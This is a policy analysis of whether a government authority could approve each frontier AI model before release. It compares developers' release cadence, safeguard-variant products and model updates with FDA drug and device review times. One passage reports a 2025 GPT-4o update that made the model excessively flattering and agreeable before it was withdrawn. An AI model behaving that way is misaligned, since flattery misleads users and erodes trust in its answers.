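# Frontier model release cadence and the feasibility of approving each model before release

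## What does approving each model before release mean?

Pre-approval of frontier AI models is a proposed rule under which a developer may not release such a model until a public authority has examined and approved it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The proposal is often called "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Supporters want someone other than the developer to check for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before the public gets access. Opponents mostly worry about delay, since developers now release models weeks apart and drug reviews take months.

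The United States has no rule requiring approval of each model before release. Its officials have tested models, asked for a delay and, in one case, forced a model off the market. News reports tend to describe all of these with the same few words, such as "vetting" and "review", but these actions differ greatly in what they require of the developer and the government.

### What the authority would have in front of it

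On 9 November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two products built on one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Release means making a model available outside the developer, whether to selected partners or to everyone, so Fable was a general release and Mythos a limited one. An authority approving each model before release would have to decide whether to treat the two products as one application or two.

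Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer places on or around a model to prevent misuse. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, but descriptions of that difference vary. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, writes that Mythos 5.2 lacks the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the technical report that Anthropic published with the models, describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive. Which description is right hardly matters to a buyer, but it would be close to the central fact for an official deciding whether to approve Mythos for release.

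Developers can also change safeguards without retraining the model. Cato Institute (2026) noted in July that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had come back after weeks offline with new guardrails, which more often passed a user's request to a weaker model. The product kept its name but behaved differently. For approval purposes, a version is a distinct model state offered to users, including an update that keeps the old product name. The rule's drafters would have to decide whether a change of safeguards alone should also need approval.

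It also matters which state of the model the testers saw. During training, a developer saves the model at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of the November pair, calls these "snapshots". It also describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Most of the company's reported evaluations used the final snapshots, but outside evaluators worked on different iterations, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without. This variation makes sense because testers need a copy without safeguards to learn what the model could do once someone defeats them, and the finished product to learn what the public will experience.

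Test results from a helpful-only variant can be hard to apply to the released model. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1, which no customer could obtain, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. An approval rule would need to specify whether such a score counts against the released model.

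A rule about release also does not cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 during prerelease testing to help complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Finally, someone has to turn "at or near the highest capability" into a test that a company can apply to its own model. One option is to use the computation used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes a less reliable guide over time. In August 2024, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) observed that no existing model reached the computing threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report. Another option is to measure ability. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a classified threshold of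 cyber capability. Measured ability is more closely related to the danger, but someone must test the model to learn whether the rule covers it.

### Notification, testing, informal consent and legal approval

Governments can be involved in a release to four degrees, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the government does nothing.

Under notification, the developer tells officials that a model exists or gives them information about it, and the release goes ahead whether or not anyone reviews what was submitted. Biden's order worked this way, requiring developers to submit the results of their own safety tests. Reporters have had trouble with this distinction. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* carries a correction explaining that the order required companies to submit internal results and did not provide for independent government tests.

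Pre-deployment testing puts the model itself in outside hands. Two government bodies do most of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does so on a voluntary footing in Britain. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, put CAISI's count at 40 pre-deployment evaluations by May 2026. Mythos 5.2 also went through testing by AISI. Neither body's agreement is a legal condition of release, so a developer who dislikes the findings can publish the model anyway. (CAISI's name has since changed. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.)

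Informal consent is harder to observe. No law requires the company to get approval, but it waits for approval anyway, because an official has asked it to or because it expects trouble if it goes ahead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the wider pattern as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If officials say nothing under such an arrangement, the developer has to guess whether it can release the model. Outsiders have to guess at the government's reasons. The Cato Institute complained that the government had evaluated models, kept them from the market and let them return while nobody knew what had made them too dangerous.

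The withdrawal of Fable 5 that summer doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The government used a legal power, export controls, rather than just asking, but it acted after the model was released, which is closer to a recall than to pre-approval.

A legal approval requirement changes the default from release to no release. Salvador defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval from a regulator, which decides based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Because the developer must wait for a decision, the review clock, meaning the time a regulator has to decide on a complete application, is a substantive part of the rule. A statute could let a model go on sale when the clock runs out, which gives the developer certainty but sets the regulator a deadline it may be unable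 to meet. It could instead keep the model off the market until the regulator approves it, in which case a slow review delays the developer.

Formal approval usually also comes with procedural safeguards that informal consent lacks. Görgen points out that the FDA makes its rules after public notice and comment, that companies can challenge its decisions in court, and that it publishes its evaluations. A developer refused by phone gets none of these safeguards, though it may get an answer the same day.

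### Regulating the product and regulating the firm

All four degrees concern a particular model. A government can instead regulate the company by checking whether it has competent people, sound testing procedures, good security and a habit of reporting accidents, without examining each model.

Some of this already exists. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out its technical and organisational procedures for assessing and reducing severe risks. The company uses it to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither regime requires a regulator to approve each new model before release.

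If an authority must approve each model, its work grows with the number of versions, which can follow each other quickly. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated only ten weeks before the release of Fable 5.2. Supervising the firms instead ties the work to the number of developers, which is small and changes slowly. However, a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and a supervisor who looks mainly at procedures may learn of it late. Actual regimes tend to combine the two approaches. The American drug law of 1938, for example, required evidence about each new drug and also let the FDA inspect the factories.

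### From drug law to the White House

The analogy begins with that law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and, as Salvador recounts, gave the FDA 60 days to deny an application. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended this period to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical trials for effectiveness.

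Support for a similar approach to AI grew in 2023. Salvador lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both testified to the Senate that year, among its public backers. He also cites the framework for AI legislation that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons from the FDA in *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. In 2024 Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the FDA comparison in detail, and Salvador published a full scheme, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. None of these proposals became law. Biden's order required only reporting, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

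Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the proposal, because the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed national security officials. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible executive order. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the order would set out a process for future AIs that might create vulnerabilities, so that they would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this is legal approval, with the burden of proof on the developer. But Hassett said "possibly", and he spoke of models that create vulnerabilities, which need not mean every model.

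The White House began to back away the same evening. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) reports that a senior official said the next day that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the aim was partnership with companies.

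A leaked draft of the order was much milder than the comparison suggested. Görgen describes it as a voluntary arrangement that would have given the government early access to the most capable models for 90 days, with a clause stating that the text did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The draft therefore proposed testing, in the sense used above. Trump nevertheless postponed the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

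He signed a version on 2 June. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, said it expressly forbade a new licensing system and answered fears of an "FDA for AI". A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. The stated policy after May was therefore voluntary testing, but that summer the government also took one model off the market and reportedly asked for another to be delayed.

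### Three predictions

People who argue about mandatory approval of every frontier model expect one of three outcomes.

Some expect a bottleneck, with finished models queuing behind a slow authority. Trump's "blocker" remark reflects this concern, as does policy analyst Daniel Castro's warning, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, that the approval process could delay a company's market access by weeks or months while a competitor had already been approved. A review that lasts longer than the gap between versions would suggest a bottleneck. Had Fable 5.1 entered a 180-day review on 1 September 2026, the date of its system card, the decision would have been due at the end of February 2027, well after Fable 5.2 was ready. But a review that starts during training may add little delay at the end. Better evidence would be the time a finished model spends waiting only for the authority, along with any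 sign that developers are holding back security fixes or skipping versions to avoid the queue.

The opposite failure is a rubber stamp, where the authority keeps pace by approving nearly every model without learning much about it. Evidence of this would include approvals that never come with a condition or a changed safeguard, and testing windows (the time between testers getting access and release) too short to do more than rerun the developer's own tests. A high approval rate is weaker evidence, because developers who expect a refusal may repair a model or never submit it, and approval statistics don't show that effect. Stronger evidence would be serious problems that keep appearing soon after approval and that a competent tester could have found beforehand. An authority might also fail in both ways, if it builds up a backlog and then clears it with lighter checks.

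The more hopeful prediction is that approval could work if riskier or newer models received longer and deeper reviews. Minor updates would pass quickly, and a few models would get months of review. Most releases would have to qualify for light review, and officials would have to be able to identify them quickly, without first doing a long review. Evidence that regulators in other fields already manage this would support the prediction. It would be weakened if models that passed light review later proved dangerous, or if a run of releases all needed the fullest review because each was the most capable yet.

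It is harder to tell which models cross a danger threshold when each improves only slightly on the last. Mowshowitz judged the biology results for Mythos 5.2 a modest improvement on earlier models and agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher danger threshold. But he wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and he was not convinced that the same methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

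## How often do frontier models come out, and what counts as a new one?

Over the past year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each launched new general-purpose language models at a median interval of three to four weeks. New flagships came less often, about every ten weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic. An approval authority would have had to examine about 15 releases from the three companies under a strict rule for what counts as new, and about 60 under a broad one.

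### A year of launches

The table below covers 1 December 2025 to 5 December 2026. It lists models of any size that read text and write text or code. Each model is dated from the day developers or the public could first use it, including as a preview. The table leaves out image, video, voice and robotics models; models with downloadable weights, such as Google's Gemma; specialised models for cyber defence or biology; and updates that kept an old name.

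| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 11: GPT-5.2 | – | 17: Gemini 3 Flash |
| Jan 2026 | – | – | – |
| Feb | 5: GPT-5.3 Codex | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 | 19: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Mar | 5: GPT-5.4; 17: GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano | – | 3: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Apr | 23: GPT-5.5 | 16: Opus 4.7 | – |
| May | 5: GPT-5.5 Instant | 28: Opus 4.8 | 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
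| Jun | – | 9: Fable 5; 30: Sonnet 5 | – |
| Jul | 9: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 24: Opus 5 | 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Aug | – | – | 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Sep | 3: GPT-6 Astra; 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna; 29: GPT-6.1 Sol | 1: Fable 5.1; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 | 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Oct | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | 7: Haiku 5.5 | 13: Gemini 4 Argon |
| Nov | 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 9: Fable 5.2 | 10: Gemini 4 Carbon; 12: Gemini 4 Hydrogen; 18: Gemini 4 Neon |
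| 1–5 Dec | – | – | – |

OpenAI's release dates before July come from Epoch AI, a research group that scores models across many benchmarks. Those from July onward come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), except for the November launch, which appears in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, a service that copies software makers' notices. Anthropic's dates up to 1 September come from its *Release notes* (2026). Its later dates are the days each Claude model reached Google's cloud platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google's launch dates come from those same notes and, before May, from Google's developer changelog (2026).

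OpenAI launched models on 12 dates, with a median gap of 27 days. Anthropic also launched on 12 dates, 21 days apart at the median, and Google DeepMind on 11, with a median of 25.5 days. That makes 35 launches and 41 models. (The table omits GPT-5.3 Instant, which 9to5Mac places in OpenAI's sequence but Epoch AI did not score. Adding it would shorten OpenAI's median somewhat.)

The launches bunch together. Seven fell in September 2026 and none in January. The gaps between consecutive launches range from two days (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen) to 77 days.

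A single product line is updated less often than these medians suggest. OpenAI's top general model changed five times after GPT-5.2, at a median interval of 75 days, and the median for Anthropic's was 69 days. Google went almost eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, then replaced Argon at the top of its range four weeks later. So a company typically has something new to submit every three to four weeks, while its flagship lasts closer to ten weeks.

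### Compared with 2023 and 2024

Epoch AI's list goes back to February 2023, which allows a rough comparison with earlier years. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 count the days on which each company launched at least one listed model, again excluding downloadable models. The figures for the last year come from the table above and overlap with 2025 by a month.

| | Launches 2023 | Launches 2024 | Launches 2025 | Launches, year to early Dec 2026 | Median gap 2024 | Median gap, latest year |
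|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 37 days | 27 days |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 105 days | 21 days |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 78 days | 25.5 days |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 26 | 35 | | |

The true acceleration is probably steeper. Epoch AI's list includes dated updates to GPT-4 and GPT-4o that kept their names, which the first table would exclude. Google's 11 launches in 2025 include three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of Gemini 2.5 Flash; counting only new names leaves six. But Epoch AI lists only models it has scored, so some older ones are missing. The 2024 medians for Anthropic and Google rest on three gaps each, so I would trust them for little more than the direction of change.

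The pace also rose within 2026. The three companies made 18 launches between 1 January and 13 August, about one every twelve days, and another 15 by 5 December, about one every eight days. A few busy weeks in the autumn account for much of the increase, and they may not repeat.

Whether the trend continues depends partly on its cause. Ethan Mollick suggested in June that companies whose models help build the next models should release them faster and faster. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this against release dates and found that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate since 2023, while OpenAI had more than doubled its rate. But SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same increase.

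### Why trackers disagree

SwiftAlerts put the mid-2026 release rate at six a year for Anthropic, five for OpenAI and four for Google. It counts only flagships and major versions and claims to exclude point releases, but its examples include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the distinction is less clear than its method note implies.

At the other extreme, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) lists 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days. These are eight models, launched on five dates. Each appears four times, in standard and "Pro" listings and a batch listing of each. Batch processing provides the same model's answers at a lower price if the customer can wait. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes Pro as a mode of the model. Anthropic's 16 entries are likewise eight models, each listed twice.

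The duplicates also distort the tracker's averages. LM Market Cap shows OpenAI releasing something every four days on average, but most of the OpenAI entries are zero days apart. The five distinct release dates are 27 days apart on average.

Other errors are smaller but matter if the count is used to calculate review times. LM Market Cap dates GPT-6 Astra to 4 September, a day later than OpenAI's own entry, and lists Fable 5.1 but omits Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024. Releasebot has two notices for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, dated 17 and 18 November, so a program that counted notices would find four models instead of two.

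Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a tally that software compiled from another tracker, counts releases by ten developers: 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. I would not rely on any of these numbers alone, but they match the trend in Epoch AI's list, with fast growth up to 2025 and slower growth in early 2026. They also show how much larger an authority's workload becomes when it covers more than three companies.

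### Sizes released together

OpenAI released three models on the same day, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, listed here from most to least capable and expensive. A regulator might reasonably accept one application for all three, because much of the paperwork would be the same.

Testing only the largest model in each family would be riskier. Luna, the smallest model in the July family, was about as capable as the best-scoring model of five months earlier. It scored 156.21 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-5.3 Codex had set the record in February with 156.22. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent three weeks after launch.

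Model names are a poor guide to which releases need full review. Google's "Flash" models are its faster and cheaper line, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.12 in August, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 154.61. The margins of error overlap, but by then there would have been little basis for a rule that required full review for "Pro" models and not for "Flash" models.

A rule that counted only new records would also be flawed, because it would exclude models that are plainly "at or near" the highest capability available. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 didn't break the record, but both scored within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, the record holder in Epoch AI's data to mid-August. That gap is well inside the margin of error.

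### One model with two sets of safeguards

Each Fable and Mythos pair counts once if the unit is the model, and twice if it is the product a customer can obtain.

Other developers now sell similar variants. Google offers organisations on an approved list versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon for defensive cybersecurity. Their technical names end in "cyber-permissive". The Neon version came out five days after the ordinary model. Google Cloud describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber differently, as a post-training version, meaning that Google trained the model further for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Cyber "purpose-trained".

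An authority should probably treat these two kinds of variant differently, and it can't tell them apart by the word "cyber" in a product name. If only the safeguards differ, earlier tests of the underlying model's abilities still apply, and the remaining question is who gets access and under what supervision. If the developer has trained the model further to find and exploit software flaws, those tests may be out of date.

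### Updates under an unchanged name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model too eager to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later said that its routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It also said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. A rule that required review only for models with new names would not have covered any of these updates.

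OpenAI still works this way. Its changelog lists "chat-latest", which directs requests to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company introduced or changed the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes the May change as an improvement to GPT-5.5 Instant's response style. In August, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT without changing its name.

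Two models can share a name at the same time. OpenAI launched a ChatGPT model called GPT-6 in the autumn. On 29 October, according to Releasebot, OpenAI made it more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old version as their main model and got the new one only after reaching their message limits.

Most of these edits concern tone, so weeks of testing for each would be hard to justify. But the GPT-4o case shows that a change of tone can cause serious problems, and a developer's description of an update is weak evidence about its side effects. A rule could require notice and a short standard set of tests for every change, and reserve full review for changes in dangerous abilities.

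The opposite also happens, when a different model answers requests made under an old name. From 15 December, Google will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. This adds no new model to the count, but a hospital or bank that relied on the approval of a named model would need to know about the switch.

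### Late checkpoints and staged releases

Gemini 2.5 Pro had four dated releases in under three months. Google published an experimental version on 25 March 2025, previews on 6 May and 5 June, and a stable version on 17 June. Epoch AI scored three of these versions at 144.63, 143.04 and 145.84, differences too small to rank them with confidence. A tester would have learned a good deal about the June version by examining the March one, but could not have known that in advance, and one ability can change even when overall scores are similar.

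This is one model in a yearly count, but it could need four approvals unless the authority specifies the exact state it has approved and requires the developer to show that later states stay close to it.

The stage of release that triggers the approval requirement also matters. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "preview" in February, and its list of supported models still labelled it that way in mid-November. If approval were required only at "general availability", the industry's term for a finished product, the requirement would still not have applied to that model after nine months of public use.

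Some models are released in stages, so their launches have no single date. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June, as 9to5Mac recounts, and made the GPT-5.6 family widely available in July, after a delay that the White House had reportedly requested. GPT-6 Astra went first to enterprise customers in OpenAI's cyber defence programme and reached other paying users over the following days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. A rule covering the first release to any outsider would apply earlier than one covering release to the public.

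### Changes to tools or safeguards alone

In January 2026 Google gave Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already public, a tool for operating a computer. Their names stayed the same, but people could do more with them, because a model that can click and type on its own can carry out a plan it could previously only describe.

The safeguards on an existing model can also change. In September Google Cloud added a programme that lets verified organisations use four existing Claude models for defensive security work with the default restrictions lifted. Fable 5 moved towards caution when it returned on 1 July with new guardrails. A sensible rule would treat loosening and tightening differently, since it would be odd to make a developer wait months for permission to tighten a filter.

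Even a repair can change a model's test results. Three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded their understanding of images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any official who had tested those models on images before the fix would also have needed to rerun the tests.

### Counting by training compute

Another approach is to count models by the computation used to train them, which would ignore changes to tools or filters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts with 90 per cent ranges how many models will pass two thresholds by the end of 2028. It gives 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the first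 threshold pose systemic risk. The second threshold came from a US export rule that the Commerce Department moved to rescind in May 2025.

Under either fixed threshold, the number of new models that qualify each year is forecast to keep rising. With a threshold that moves with the frontier, the number stays nearly flat. If the rule covers every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median forecast is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, across all developers.

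The forecast is hard to check because the release notes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give prices and input limits for many models but no training compute, so outsiders cannot use them to count how many models have crossed either threshold. Launches since the forecast also make it less clear what counts as one model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart, and if the second is the first with further training, a compute rule might treat them as one model or as two. A small model like Luna can also match an earlier record, presumably with less compute, which weakens the case for using compute to judge danger.

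### A low and a high yearly count

The low count of 15 includes only launches of a new top general-purpose model by each of the three companies. During the year, OpenAI had six (GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra and 6.2 Astra), Anthropic had six (Opus 4.6 through 4.8 and the three Fable models), and Google had three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon and Carbon). SwiftAlerts' yearly rates for the same companies also add up to 15, though it covers a different period and chooses models differently.

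The high count treats every documented version as a separate case, including variants for approved users and updates under an old name.

| What the high count includes | Number |
|---|---|
| Models in the first table | 41 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 4 |
| Cyber variants from OpenAI (2) and Google (4) | 6 |
| OpenAI's biology models, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Rosalind | 2 |
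| OpenAI updates and fixes under an unchanged name | 6 |
| Return of Fable 5 with new guardrails | 1 |
| Total | 61 |

That rounds to 60 a year. The true number could easily be higher, because developers need not announce every change and this count excludes added tools and the Claude models with lifted restrictions on Google's platform. Neither count includes xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers. For the three companies alone, 15 a year means a new case about every 24 days, and 60 a year means one about every six days.

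## How long do drug and device reviews take, and what happens when the product changes?

Sixty cases a year would be a light load for the FDA. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies filed 157 applications to sell drugs and biological products, and more than 4,000 requests to sell a medical device on the ground that it resembles an existing one. But a new drug typically takes eight months to a year from application to approval, and the most common kind of device request takes four to five months. Changes to products already on sale far outnumber new products, and companies can make many of those changes without waiting for the agency.

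### Years of trials before the clock starts

A company usually tests a new drug in people in three phases before applying for approval. According to the FDA's public guide to drug development, phase 1 takes several months and mainly tests safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 takes from several months to two years. Phase 3, which measures benefits and side effects in hundreds or thousands of patients, takes one to four years.

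Money can't shorten all of this, because the body needs time to respond. The FDA approved Foundayo, a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly, in April 2026 based on two trials with 72 weeks of treatment, according to the FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). Patients start on a low dose and spend at least 30 days at each level, so reaching the highest dose takes at least 150 days.

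None of this time counts towards the review clock. After the trials, the company sends the FDA the results, along with details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, a step called filing. For a new molecule or a biological product, the clock starts after those 60 days. The FDA then aims to decide within ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority one, which generally means the drug would be a significant improvement for a serious condition. If an application for a new molecule arrived on 1 January, the decision would be due in early September under priority review, or early the following January under standard review. For other drugs, the ten or six months run from the day the application arrives.

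The FDA agreed these goals with drug makers, whose fees pay for much of the work, and promised to meet them in 90 per cent of cases. If it misses a goal, the drug is not automatically approved. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, among new molecules and biological products submitted in fiscal year 2024, the agency decided 38 of 40 priority cases on time, and 27 of the 29 standard cases that had come due.

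In fiscal year 2025, the median time from submission to approval was 12.0 months for standard applications and 8.0 months for priority ones. Those figures equal the goals plus the 60-day filing period, which suggests that the deadlines largely determine how long reviews take. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues have linked approvals made just before a deadline to more safety problems later. The median for standard applications was well above the goal in fiscal year 2023, at 15.0 months, partly because many applications had three-month extensions.

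Some drugs need more than one round of review. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76 per cent of priority ones and 68 per cent of standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures. In other cases it sends the company a list of deficiencies. If the company's answer involves only minor matters, such as final labelling, the FDA aims to decide within two months of getting it. A more substantial answer takes up to six months more.

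Reviews used to take much longer. In the late 1980s, before Congress introduced company fees in 1992, the median was 29 months, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. At that time, more than 70 per cent of new medicines reached patients abroad before they reached Americans.

### Priority vouchers and the seven-week review

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster track, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Each voucher entitles one named product to a decision within one to two months of filing. The product must serve at least one of five national priorities, which include responding to a public health crisis, making medicines more affordable and moving production to the United States.

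The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes how the agency planned to speed up reviews. Companies submit parts of the application as they finish them and stay in close contact with reviewers. The review team then takes its recommendation to a council of senior officials from several disciplines, in a meeting modelled on those where hospital specialists discuss a cancer patient. The legal standard for approval stays the same. When it awarded the first vouchers, the FDA reserved the right to take longer if an application was incomplete or a factory had violated manufacturing rules.

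The FDA has published actual review times for at least three of these drugs. It approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after filing, and Foundayo after 50 days, 294 days before its ordinary goal date.

The FDA probably had Foundayo's application for more than 50 days. The ordinary goal date was 20 January 2027. Counting back ten months and then the 60-day filing period puts the application's arrival at around 20 January 2026, about ten weeks before approval. Some parts may have arrived earlier under rolling review. Other voucher decisions concerned products the agency already knew, such as a higher dose of semaglutide, an established weight-loss drug.

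The programme may already be over. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency has stopped moving it forward, which the Department of Health and Human Services disputes. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several at least eight months sooner than usual. It has awarded none since Commissioner Marty Makary, who created the programme, left in May. Nine drugs remain in the programme, and career scientists again oversee their timetables.

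Critics objected to the speed of the reviews and to how the FDA chose the drugs. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" (quoted in Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). She argued that it carried a serious risk of political influence for little practical gain, because many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that the programme gave political appointees a say in reviews.

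The first voucher approval came only in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether reviewers missed rare side effects. The programme shows that the FDA can finish some reviews in about seven weeks when it picks a few products and gives them senior attention. It is much weaker evidence that the agency could do the same for all 157 applications in a year.

### Three classes of device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines what its maker must do before selling it. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages. Their makers must follow general rules on manufacturing and labelling, but most are exempt from sending the FDA an application before they start selling. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, most of which need clearance. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm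 if they failed, such as heart valves and implanted pacemakers, and these generally need full approval.

To get clearance, usually called 510(k) after a section of the law, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Many makers can do this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

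The De Novo route is for new devices that have no predicate but aren't dangerous enough to warrant full approval. It lets the FDA place such a device in Class I or II and set rules for its type. Later makers can use that device as their predicate.

Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, requires the maker to prove that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The FDA can consult an advisory panel of outside experts, in which case its goal for review time is much longer.

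| Route | FDA's goal for a decision | Average total time | Received in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | No review | – | – |
| 510(k) clearance | 90 FDA days | 139 days (fiscal year 2024) | 4,151 |
| De Novo | 150 FDA days | – | 69 |
| Premarket approval | 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel | 302 days (fiscal year 2023) | 90 |

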